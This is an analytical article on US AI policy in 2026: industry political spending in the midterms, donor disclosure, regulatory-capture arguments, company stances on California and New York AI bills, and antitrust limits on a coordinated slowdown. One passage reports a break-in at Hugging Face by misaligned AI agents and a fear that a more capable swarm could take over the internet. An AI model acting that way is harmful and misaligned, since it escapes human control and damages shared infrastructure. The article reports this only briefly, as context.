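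The accord also lets the companies choose their auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. OpenAI already counts its pilots with outside evaluators towards the accord, including one with Goodfire, a company it had explored buying. The companies agreed to develop further standards together, and two of the executives who signed also sit on the president's technology council. Those two can help decide their companies' obligations to the public both as signatories and as government advisers.

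### The charge of a partisan network

Some conservatives think it is the safety experts who have too much influence over government, and Sacks has made a related accusation against Anthropic. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, calls these experts a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". It argues that people who used to police speech on social media are moving into AI, where donors, evaluators and sympathetic journalists help one another gain power.

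Investors in AI companies fund some of the organisations that assess those companies. Matheny and Alstott both worked in the Biden White House, and a former Biden economic adviser was the first head of the US AI Safety Institute. These ties give conservatives good reason to ask whether the field listens to them.

The article's main example is weaker. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Trump's account in 2021, and two years later joined a committee advising OpenAI on grants. The article says he "lobbied for censorship", but it also describes his suggestions, such as a seven-day delay on posts, as alternatives to banning Trump or simply restoring his account. People who care about free speech can still object to such restrictions. But the OpenAI programme gave out ten $100,000 grants for experiments in public participation, which is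 very different from testing whether a model can help build a weapon. One person's career also can't show that a profession has moved between fields.

The article also criticizes METR because its chief executive has advocated open borders and because it works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Someone's view on immigration is little evidence of whether they can measure what an AI agent can do. RAND's federal money comes from administrations of both parties, so it ties RAND to whichever administration is in office and is poor evidence of loyalty to the Democrats. The claim that AI companies "commission evaluations" also needs qualifying, since METR takes no payment for its work.

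The charge of partisanship is especially weak in Congress, because the experts have found allies in both parties. Two of the three senators who led work on AI under Schumer were Republicans, and both had Horizon fellows. Josh Hawley, a Republican, co-wrote the licensing plan that worried the critics Politico quoted. Outside Congress, Bannon wants a pause in the race to superintelligence. The experts may well share too narrow a view of what matters about AI, as several of the academics Politico quoted argued from the left.

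## Who is spending money on elections over AI rules, and what do they want?

Technology executives and investors have also tried to influence AI policy by spending money on elections. Two rival networks of political groups spent a combined total of more than $100 million on the US congressional midterm elections of 3 November 2026. One network, Leading the Future, supports candidates who favour light federal rules, and the other, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter ones. Most of the money on both sides comes from people in technology.

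Each network combines two kinds of organisation. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it can't give money to candidates and must name its donors. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy nonprofit that may do some election work and doesn't have to make its donors public.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its biggest donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who together gave $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies, so rules that slowed the industry could cost these donors a lot. They may also believe such rules would be bad for the country.

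The network announced early on that donors had committed $140 million, but some of that never arrived. The Brockmans backed out of giving a second $25 million. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, says the group wants a "smart national regulatory framework for AI" (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). Reuters reports that the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Build American AI, its affiliated 501(c)(4), wants Congress to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. A strict federal law could do more than fifty different state laws, but a weak one would mostly remove the states' rules.

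Leading the Future pays for ads through two other super PACs, Think Big, which focuses on Democrats, and American Mission, which focuses on Republicans. Its main target was Alex Bores, a state legislator behind New York's AI safety law, who was running in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Think Big spent more than $8 million against him. The candidates the network supported early on included Chris Gober, a Texas Republican and Trump ally.

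Voters who saw these ads often had no way to tell that they were about AI policy. The Los Angeles Times describes a deliberate strategy of talking about whatever voters in a district care about, which the cryptocurrency industry had used successfully in 2024. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat, Ben McAdams, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. An ad for Gober called him a "MAGA warrior". A donor who wanted both men in Congress presumably did not choose them for their views on Trump.

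The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Think Big and American Mission had put over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026). If the complaint is right, the public knows who paid for the ads but not who received the money.

### Public First

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Public First's central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4). Three super PACs are tied to it: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and one also called Public First.

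Anthropic is the best-known donor. Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action $20 million in February and listed the policies it hoped to promote. They were transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, regulation aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no pre-emption of state laws unless Congress passes something stronger. The company denied that these policies were for its own benefit, since they would mean more scrutiny of companies like it. (Whether AI companies gain from rules they ask for is a separate question.)

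Anthropic barred Public First Action from using the $20 million to influence federal elections, but news outlets widely assumed it would pay for election ads, and neither organization corrected them. The restriction became public only when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Transformer thinks the misunderstanding probably helped Public First, because candidates and other donors thought it was a stronger rival to Leading the Future than it really was. When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, it said publicly that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

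The restriction separates Anthropic from the elections less than it seems to. Tax rules forbid a 501(c)(4) organisation from making election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of its spending. Under this reading, each dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spends on public education allows it to spend almost a dollar more of other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's gifts also pay for work that those donors might otherwise have had to fund.

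Five Anthropic staff personally gave nearly two-thirds of the $4.91 million that the Public First super PAC had raised by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million, and Peter Lofgren, Shauna Kravec, Jan Leike and Nicholas Joseph gave about $2.15 million between them. Other donors include Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind, who gave $250,000. Cohen told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending.

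These named gifts are a small part of what the network says it has raised. In June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's own figure, which nobody outside the group has been able to confirm. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. If the total is right, well over $50 million came from donors the group hasn't named. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, but this seems to combine the June total with Anthropic's July gift.

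Public First spent the most on supporting Bores, between $13 million and $15 million. It also backed Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. The Republicans it backed included Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

Other safety donors worked outside the network. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, raised $11.7 million for a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). It also names individual donors, including a researcher at OpenAI and one at Redwood Research, which has helped investigate OpenAI's safety failures. An evaluator's staff are entitled to political views, but a company that gets a harsh report will be quick to bring up their donations. Evaluators would therefore be wise to disclose the large ones themselves.

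### How a donor's name disappears

Super PACs have to name their donors, but a 501(c)(4) organisation can make the name useless:

1. A donor gives $1 million to the 501(c)(4), which doesn't have to publish the donor's name.
2. The 501(c)(4) gives $1 million to a super PAC.
3. The super PAC reports the 501(c)(4) as the source of the money.
4. A voter who looks up the super PAC finds the name of an organisation and can't trace the money any further.

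By April 2026 Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs this way, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic was its only disclosed donor and had ruled out this use of its money, so the $5.5 million must have come from undisclosed donors. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors. The finding is harder to dismiss as partisan because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is on the same side of the argument as Public First Action.

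By early July Public First Action had sent more than $11 million to its own super PACs, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. It had also given $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates. Latino Victory Fund spent $2 million on Rutinel's primary and didn't have to report the gift until after the vote, so Colorado voters chose their candidate without knowing about the gift from an AI policy group. The arrangement was legal, and Public First's spokesman confirmed the gift and said that Latino Victory Fund had decided which ads to run.

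Two 501(c)(4) organisations that want lighter regulation also keep their donors private. Build American AI gets money from Leading the Future, whose donors are public, but Transformer thinks Build American AI almost certainly has other funders. Innovation Council Action, led by Trump's former deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, supports the administration's approach to AI and has said it plans to spend $100 million. As of April, neither had passed money to a super PAC, though Transformer expected Innovation Council Action to create one. Public First Action was then the only one of the three 501(c)(4)s hiding who was paying for a super PAC's campaign.

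That is a narrow test, because undisclosed money can affect politics without going through a super PAC. For example, Build American AI has run ads on pre-emption that undisclosed donors could have helped pay for. In June the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against OpenAI's conduct, linked Build American AI to fake social media accounts, including one that posed as an AI critic and posted memes encouraging violence. Build American AI replied that the accounts weren't a core part of its strategy.

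Some donors have a good reason to want privacy. An engineer, for example, might not want to be seen donating to one side if their company's president funds the other. But this reason is much weaker for someone who gives $1 million, and requiring only large donors to be named would still protect the engineer.

### Why the totals disagree

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives the largest published total. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) uses FEC records to count what the two networks spent on candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals from after the election.

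| Amount | Source of the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center, 29 September | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups on both sides |
| $48 million | An analysis shared with Curi, 14 October | Spending on races by AI safety groups and donors |
| $50.7 million | Sledge, 29 October | Both networks' spending on primaries |
| At least $54 million | NDTV Profit, November | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms |
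| Over $63 million | Public First's own count, via NDTV Profit | Public First's spending on the midterms |

These figures overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Amodei's $1 million, for example, could appear in both of the first two rows. Public First's $63 million is far more than appeared in FEC records. Leading the Future accounted for $27.38 million of the spending on primaries, which leaves about $23 million for Public First, and neither network spent much on the general election before late October. The rest of Public First's total may include public education and gifts to other groups' super PACs, but the group did its own counting, so outsiders can't check.

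The $180 million figure includes money from people who want more AI regulation, so it is not the amount spent against regulation. The Campaign Legal Center treats "Big AI" as a single industry that is buying influence, and includes Anthropic in it. That grouping makes sense if the worry is that a few rich people in one business have too much say.

In February, Leading the Future had looked likely to overwhelm its opponents. Curi's report shows that by October those opponents were announcing new money every week, and Ron Conway, a Democratic donor who had supported Leading the Future, regretted giving. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in effective altruism, told Curi that Leading the Future's own fundraising had prompted him to donate.

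These counts are all incomplete. Meta planned to put $65 million into two groups of its own for state-level contests. Anthropic also set up a conventional political action committee in April. Each employee can contribute up to $5,000 a year to the committee, which can give the money directly to candidates.

### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still uncalled. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races. The difference in success rates, 85% against 59%, does not show that Leading the Future's money worked better.

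Leading the Future put a lot of its money into safe seats, and a donor can get a nearly perfect record by giving only to candidates who were going to win anyway. Most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarised in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where American Mission and a linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

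Democrats did very well in the November election, which helped or hurt candidates regardless of their views on AI. In Florida, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, beat Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First had supported. Moskowitz might have won without any help. Both networks also spent money on Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma, so a win for him would count as a success for both.

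Even the Bores race, which Leading the Future's supporters can claim as a win, is hard to interpret. Bores lost although Public First spent at least $13 million helping him and Leading the Future spent only about $8 million attacking him, so the difference in spending doesn't explain his loss. Hashim and Irwin point out that the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

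To find out what the spending achieved, a researcher would need to compare candidates who got money with candidates who didn't but had similar chances beforehand. Close primaries are the best place to look, because few voters know the candidates and voters can't choose by party. By Sledge's count, only about 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races.

Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and now supports state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. It also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, there is plenty of evidence that the industry acted but very little that it shifted policy.

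The $8 million spent on attacks against Bores may have discouraged other legislators from writing AI bills, an effect that election results can't show. Eliosoff said he gave money because he feared legislators would be deterred in this way. Leading the Future also doesn't need a majority in Congress to stop a bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one.

### Greg Brockman's two positions

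OpenAI's leaders have called for federal AI safety rules, and Brockman signed the White House accord for the company. He had also given $25 million to a group trying to keep supporters of strict AI rules out of Congress. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks.

OpenAI answered that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Brockman's spokesperson wouldn't discuss the donations, but Brockman wrote in 2025 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". Someone could support regulation and still oppose state AI laws if they wanted one good federal law and thought a patchwork of state laws would get in its way.

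The claim that the donation had nothing to do with OpenAI is harder to accept. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found Leading the Future and advised Brockman on his political spending. Brockman has described that spending as serving OpenAI's mission. Although he donated his own money, he has a large financial interest in the company.

OpenAI's employees evidently didn't find the distinction convincing either, and their protests were part of the reason the Brockmans withdrew the second $25 million. This is one of the few times a check on a company's political influence has visibly worked, and it depended on journalists seeing the first donation in public filings.

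Amodei's $1 million gift deserves the same scrutiny because he also runs a frontier AI company, owns a lot of it and gave as an individual. His gift was much smaller, and it supported roughly what Anthropic says in public, so it doesn't raise the same doubt about the company's real position. But he was still trying to help choose the people who will regulate his company. OpenAI could clear up most of the doubt about its own position by saying whether it agreed with the campaign against Bores.

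### OpenAI's coalition and its subpoenas

In California, OpenAI pledged $10 million to the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a political action committee that promotes child safety rules for AI. As of April 2026, OpenAI was its only funder. In March the coalition asked child safety groups to endorse its list of priorities. The campaign looked to some of the people invited as if it came from children's advocates. Some groups told the San Francisco Standard that they hadn't known how involved OpenAI was, and at least two withdrew when they found out.

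The priorities were fairly uncontroversial, and a company may well want children to be safe. But the groups needed to know who was paying before they signed, because their endorsement lent the list their reputation, and lawmakers might give it less weight if they knew it came from an AI company.

A few months earlier, OpenAI had demanded to know who was funding its critics. During 2025 it sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop its restructuring. The Midas Project received one. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered another to his home, and that it asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

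Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to find out whether Musk was funding or coordinating the groups. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case, and Kwon argued this raised fair questions about who was behind it. Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk didn't fund them.

Musk owns a rival AI company, so if he had been secretly paying OpenAI's critics, that would have been a serious conflict of interest and the public ought to have known. This justifies asking about money from Musk, but it doesn't obviously justify subpoenaing a small nonprofit's conversations with legislators about a state AI bill. Complying with such a subpoena is expensive, and other critics may have kept quiet to avoid getting one. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

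If advocacy groups had been required to name their large donors, OpenAI could have learned whether Musk was one of them without anyone handing over private messages. The children's groups would also have known who was paying for the coalition.

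## Do AI companies call for regulation because it benefits them?

When Anthropic gave money to promote stricter AI rules, it said the rules would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. David Sacks had already accused it of promoting regulation for its own benefit. In October 2025, when Sacks was the White House's AI adviser, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Lee (2025) recounts in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. He also said the company was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

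Others had made the charge before him. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in October 2023 that some large companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open models, which anyone can download and modify. Marc Andreessen argued in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", that the heads of AI companies would make more money if regulation shielded a few approved firms from start-ups and open models. Put together, the accusation runs like this:

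1. A leading AI company warns legislators that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Legislators respond by requiring tests, reports or licences.
3. The leading company can easily afford to comply. A start-up can't, and the developer of an open model may be unable to comply at any price, because it can't control what people do with the model after they download it.
4. The leading company ends up with fewer rivals and can charge more.

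Someone can sincerely believe the warning in step 1 and still profit from step 4, so a company does little to answer the accusation by insisting that it is sincere. The accusers also have financial interests. Andreessen and Sacks have invested in many companies that AI rules could slow down, and Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. That doesn't answer the charge, because a company can agree with a government about most things and still want a rule that hurts its rivals. Amodei later gave a better answer in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to bills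 that exempt companies below a certain size.

### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in a 1983 paper, "Raising Rivals' Costs", how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs competitors more, they have to raise their prices or sell less, and the company can then charge more. It gains if its price rises by more than its own cost per unit. It doesn't need to drive anyone out of business, or to lose money first as a company does when it cuts prices to ruin a rival. The standard example is an industry-wide wage agreement in American coal mining. Large mechanised mines could gain from higher wages because their smaller rivals needed more labour for each ton of coal.

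Safety rules can have the same effect when compliance costs are fixed. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $5 million a year on tests and paperwork. For a firm with $50 million in annual revenue, that is 10% of revenue, which might be all of its profit. For a firm with $65 billion in revenue, it is under 0.01%. If the large firm makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it can recover the $5 million by winning just $10 million of business from struggling rivals.

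If the law applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, the $50 million firm would pay nothing, and the smallest firm covered would pay 1% of its revenue. That is still 130 times the share that the $65 billion firm pays, but a company of that size can usually survive the cost. A threshold like this therefore removes most of the large firm's advantage over start-ups, but not over mid-sized companies.

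The example also assumes that every company has the same compliance costs, which is wrong for any rule that delays a product. If a new model would have raised the large firm's sales by 10%, a month's delay would cost the firm about $540 million in sales, more than a hundred times the cost of the paperwork. A leading company that wanted to hurt its rivals would therefore prefer rules that require paperwork to rules that can stop a release.

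### Baptists and bootleggers

A firm might want a rule because it raises rivals' costs, but legislators don't like to be seen handing out favours. The economist Bruce Yandle, also in 1983, suggested how firms get such rules anyway, using the example of laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them. The two groups didn't need to cooperate.

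Andreessen applied this theory to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and company executives as the bootleggers. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong. Alcohol did a lot of harm, regardless of who profited from Sunday closing laws. The theory also applies to opponents of regulation. Some people oppose AI rules on principle because they care about free speech or open science, and investors who expect to profit from lighter rules can rely on their arguments in the same way.

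Campaigners tend to care about a rule's goal, while firms care about who has to do what. In the 1970s, American environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Eastern producers of dirty coal could accept a rule that made new power plants install smoke-cleaning equipment even if they burned cleaner western coal, because it reduced the advantage of cleaner coal. If AI companies call for regulation because it benefits them, we should expect them to argue for details that burden smaller rivals.

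### What companies did about particular laws

The table shows what companies did about six measures. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were all meant to make developers of the most advanced models manage catastrophic risks.

| Measure | Companies and investors in favour | Who opposed or weakened it | Effect on small rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | OpenAI, in general terms | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral sought lighter duties for general-purpose models | Some paperwork for all developers of such models; the heaviest duties depend on computing power |
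| EU code of practice (2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed | Meta refused; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Voluntary, with simpler compliance for small firms |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz | None, because it never became law |
| SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Industry groups and Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI sought another way to comply | Full duties only above $500 million in revenue |
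| RAISE Act (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, once it resembled SB 53 | Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups; Clark criticised an early version | Full duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Federal pre-emption of state laws (2025–26) | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic | Fewer state laws to follow |

OpenAI's conduct in 2023 looks the most inconsistent. In May, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Time magazine then revealed that OpenAI had been asking the EU for less regulation. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, the company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk, a classification that would have brought heavy duties. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out earlier wording that OpenAI had objected to. Google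 and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so the change can't be attributed to OpenAI alone. The final Act did impose separate duties on general-purpose models.

These duties are a mixed result for small developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, although the Act is easier on open models. The strictest rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A company with far less revenue than Google can cross that threshold, which gave Mistral a reason to lobby too. Support for the later code of practice, which explains how to comply with the Act, wasn't limited to incumbents. Most of the big developers signed it, but so did Mistral, one of the smaller ones, and the main company to refuse was Meta, one of the largest.

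#### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold that protected start-ups. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators dropped a planned new state regulator and limited the state's power to sue a developer before any harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he now says Anthropic was ambivalent. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the most expensive models and smaller ones might also be dangerous.

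Start-ups and investors had a better objection than the cost of paperwork, because many start-ups build their products on open models that others paid to train. If Meta had stopped releasing open models for fear of liability for how others used them, even companies far below the $100 million threshold would have suffered. The bill's amendments tried to limit this harm by protecting people who spent less than $10 million adapting a model, but couldn't guarantee that Meta would keep releasing models.

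SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is mostly about transparency. Large developers must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with the EU code or a federal testing agreement instead.

Amodei exaggerates slightly when he says SB 53 completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a large enough model still has to publish some basic information and report serious incidents. But few companies that small could pay for so much training, apart from start-ups with very rich investors, so the law shows little sign of an attempt to crush small rivals.

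The law could still have helped Anthropic against large competitors by raising their costs. Anthropic had been publishing a safety policy since 2023, so a law requiring one cost it almost nothing, while OpenAI or xAI may have had to spend more to catch up. The effect was probably small, because the main competitors had also published policies by 2025, and holding them to those policies had no obvious downside for the public.

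Amodei also says that Anthropic objected to SB 1047's lower threshold. Raising it would have helped smaller companies, but a threshold of $500 million in revenue would also have exempted Anthropic as recently as 2023.

#### The RAISE Act and pre-emption

Clark's comments on the RAISE Act fit the capture theory badly. In June 2025 he complained that its fines could endanger smaller companies, and one of the bill's sponsors replied that he had written it so as not to cover them. A company trying to load costs onto start-ups would hardly raise this problem in public. (It might raise it to weaken a law that would apply to itself, though, and concern for small business is a popular way to do that.)

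Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only after legislators accepted changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

Anthropic broke with most of the industry on federal pre-emption of state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Later attempts at pre-emption had also failed by February 2026, according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). Amodei opposed the ban and still opposes broad pre-emption, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

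The best argument for pre-emption is that if all fifty states have their own rules, fixed costs like those in the $5 million example add up, and they burden small companies most. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are poor examples of this problem because their full duties apply only to big companies, but state laws on other subjects, such as automated hiring, can apply to much smaller ones. Large companies would benefit from pre-emption too, and they would no longer be subject to the strictest state safety laws, which were written for them.

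### The opposite accusation

Many critics of the industry think AI companies mainly practise corrosive capture, by preventing or weakening rules. This was also the main worry of most experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

The record fits the accusation that AI companies try to weaken regulation much better than the accusation that they use it to keep out small rivals. Companies lobbied to lighten the EU AI Act, defeat California's SB 1047, soften New York's RAISE Act and override state AI laws, and several of the biggest have spent heavily trying to avoid regulation. Sam Altman once asked for a licensing system, but no company has obtained one that keeps small rivals out. Where size thresholds exist, they mostly protect start-ups.

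Anthropic is a partial exception because it supported SB 53 and opposed pre-emption. But it also asked for a weaker SB 1047, and the law it endorsed most warmly mainly required things it already did. Both accusations could be true of the same company, since it could fight a strict rule and then welcome a mild one that burdens its rivals slightly more.

To call this regulatory capture, one would still have to show that the weaker rules were worse for the public. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since a fine for a late document can be too high and a state regulator with no technical staff might do little good.

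A company's general support for regulation is very weak evidence about its motives, because it commits the company to nothing until someone writes the rules. Support for a specific bill is better evidence if the bill could pass soon and would burden the company. Altman's 2023 call for licensing therefore counts for little, and Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 counts for a bit more. Backing a rule that could stop the company's own next model would be much stronger evidence.

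### Who would gain from a slowdown?

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He thought that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

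His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, frontier companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. "Pacing" meant taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, rather than stopping training. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support the same day.

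Competitors objected that a slowdown would keep the current leaders ahead. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a slowdown "would lock in the advantage of the small number of labs" with the most computing power and money. David Bellamy, who works on open models at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimated that his institute was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Perplexity, an AI search company, said people should be sceptical of any company that asks for regulation protecting its own position. All three organisations are trying to catch up with the leaders, and Perplexity also backs Leading the Future. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, similarly warned that rivals shut out of a market must either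 sell themselves to a leader or close.

Whether they are right depends on who has to slow down. Take a follower six months behind the leader, and suppose that both normally improve at the same speed:

- If everyone slows to half speed, the follower needs twelve months to reach the level the leader has today. Its delay has doubled.
- If only the leader slows to half speed, the follower catches up with it completely in twelve months.

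In his exchange with Baker, Amodei said he favoured the second version, which would hold back the very best models without constraining companies that were catching up. He wrote that this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". But in his September essay, he had promised that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". These claims are hard to reconcile. Perhaps he meant in the essay that no frontier company would lose ground to another, but the leaders would still give up much of their advantage over Cohere and the other companies behind them.

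A slowdown could benefit the leading companies even if it had no effect on start-ups. Frontier companies spend enormous sums on new models partly because their rivals do. If they all slowed down together, each could sell its existing models for longer and spend less on replacing them. Ordinary cartels profit in a similar way, by agreeing to produce less. But investors were about to buy Anthropic's shares in the hope of rapid growth, which slower progress could reduce. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but didn't want the industry to regulate itself. It isn't clear whether Anthropic would gain or lose overall, and the answer probably depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how many companies join.

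#### Sacks's challenge

Sacks responded to the essay by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. In a post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that they had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission and should stop pretending they needed to "form a cartel". He added that slowing down was good business, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits and customers prefer predictable products. If they didn't slow down on their own, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

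A company could be sincere in calling for regulation and still refuse to slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' dilemma in July. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to the others while the danger remained. Staff at several labs signed a letter that month asking for a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at once, according to Fortune (2026).

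Members of a cartel face the same dilemma, which weakens Amodei's argument. Each wants the others to cut production while it secretly sells more, so a cartel also needs an agreement, a way to check on its members and some punishment for cheating. A company's desire for all three is therefore not evidence of either a sincere or a selfish motive. Sacks's other point is stronger, because some precautions are in a company's own interest and it can take them without waiting for its rivals.

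### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a coordinated pause could violate it. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. A pause is, on its face, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

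Even if a court agreed to weigh benefits and harms, safety might not count as a benefit. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument. It held that Congress had decided competition was good, and that courts couldn't exempt an industry because competition there was risky. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought the product. But a company that relied on that leniency could face years of lawsuits and damages of three times the harm.

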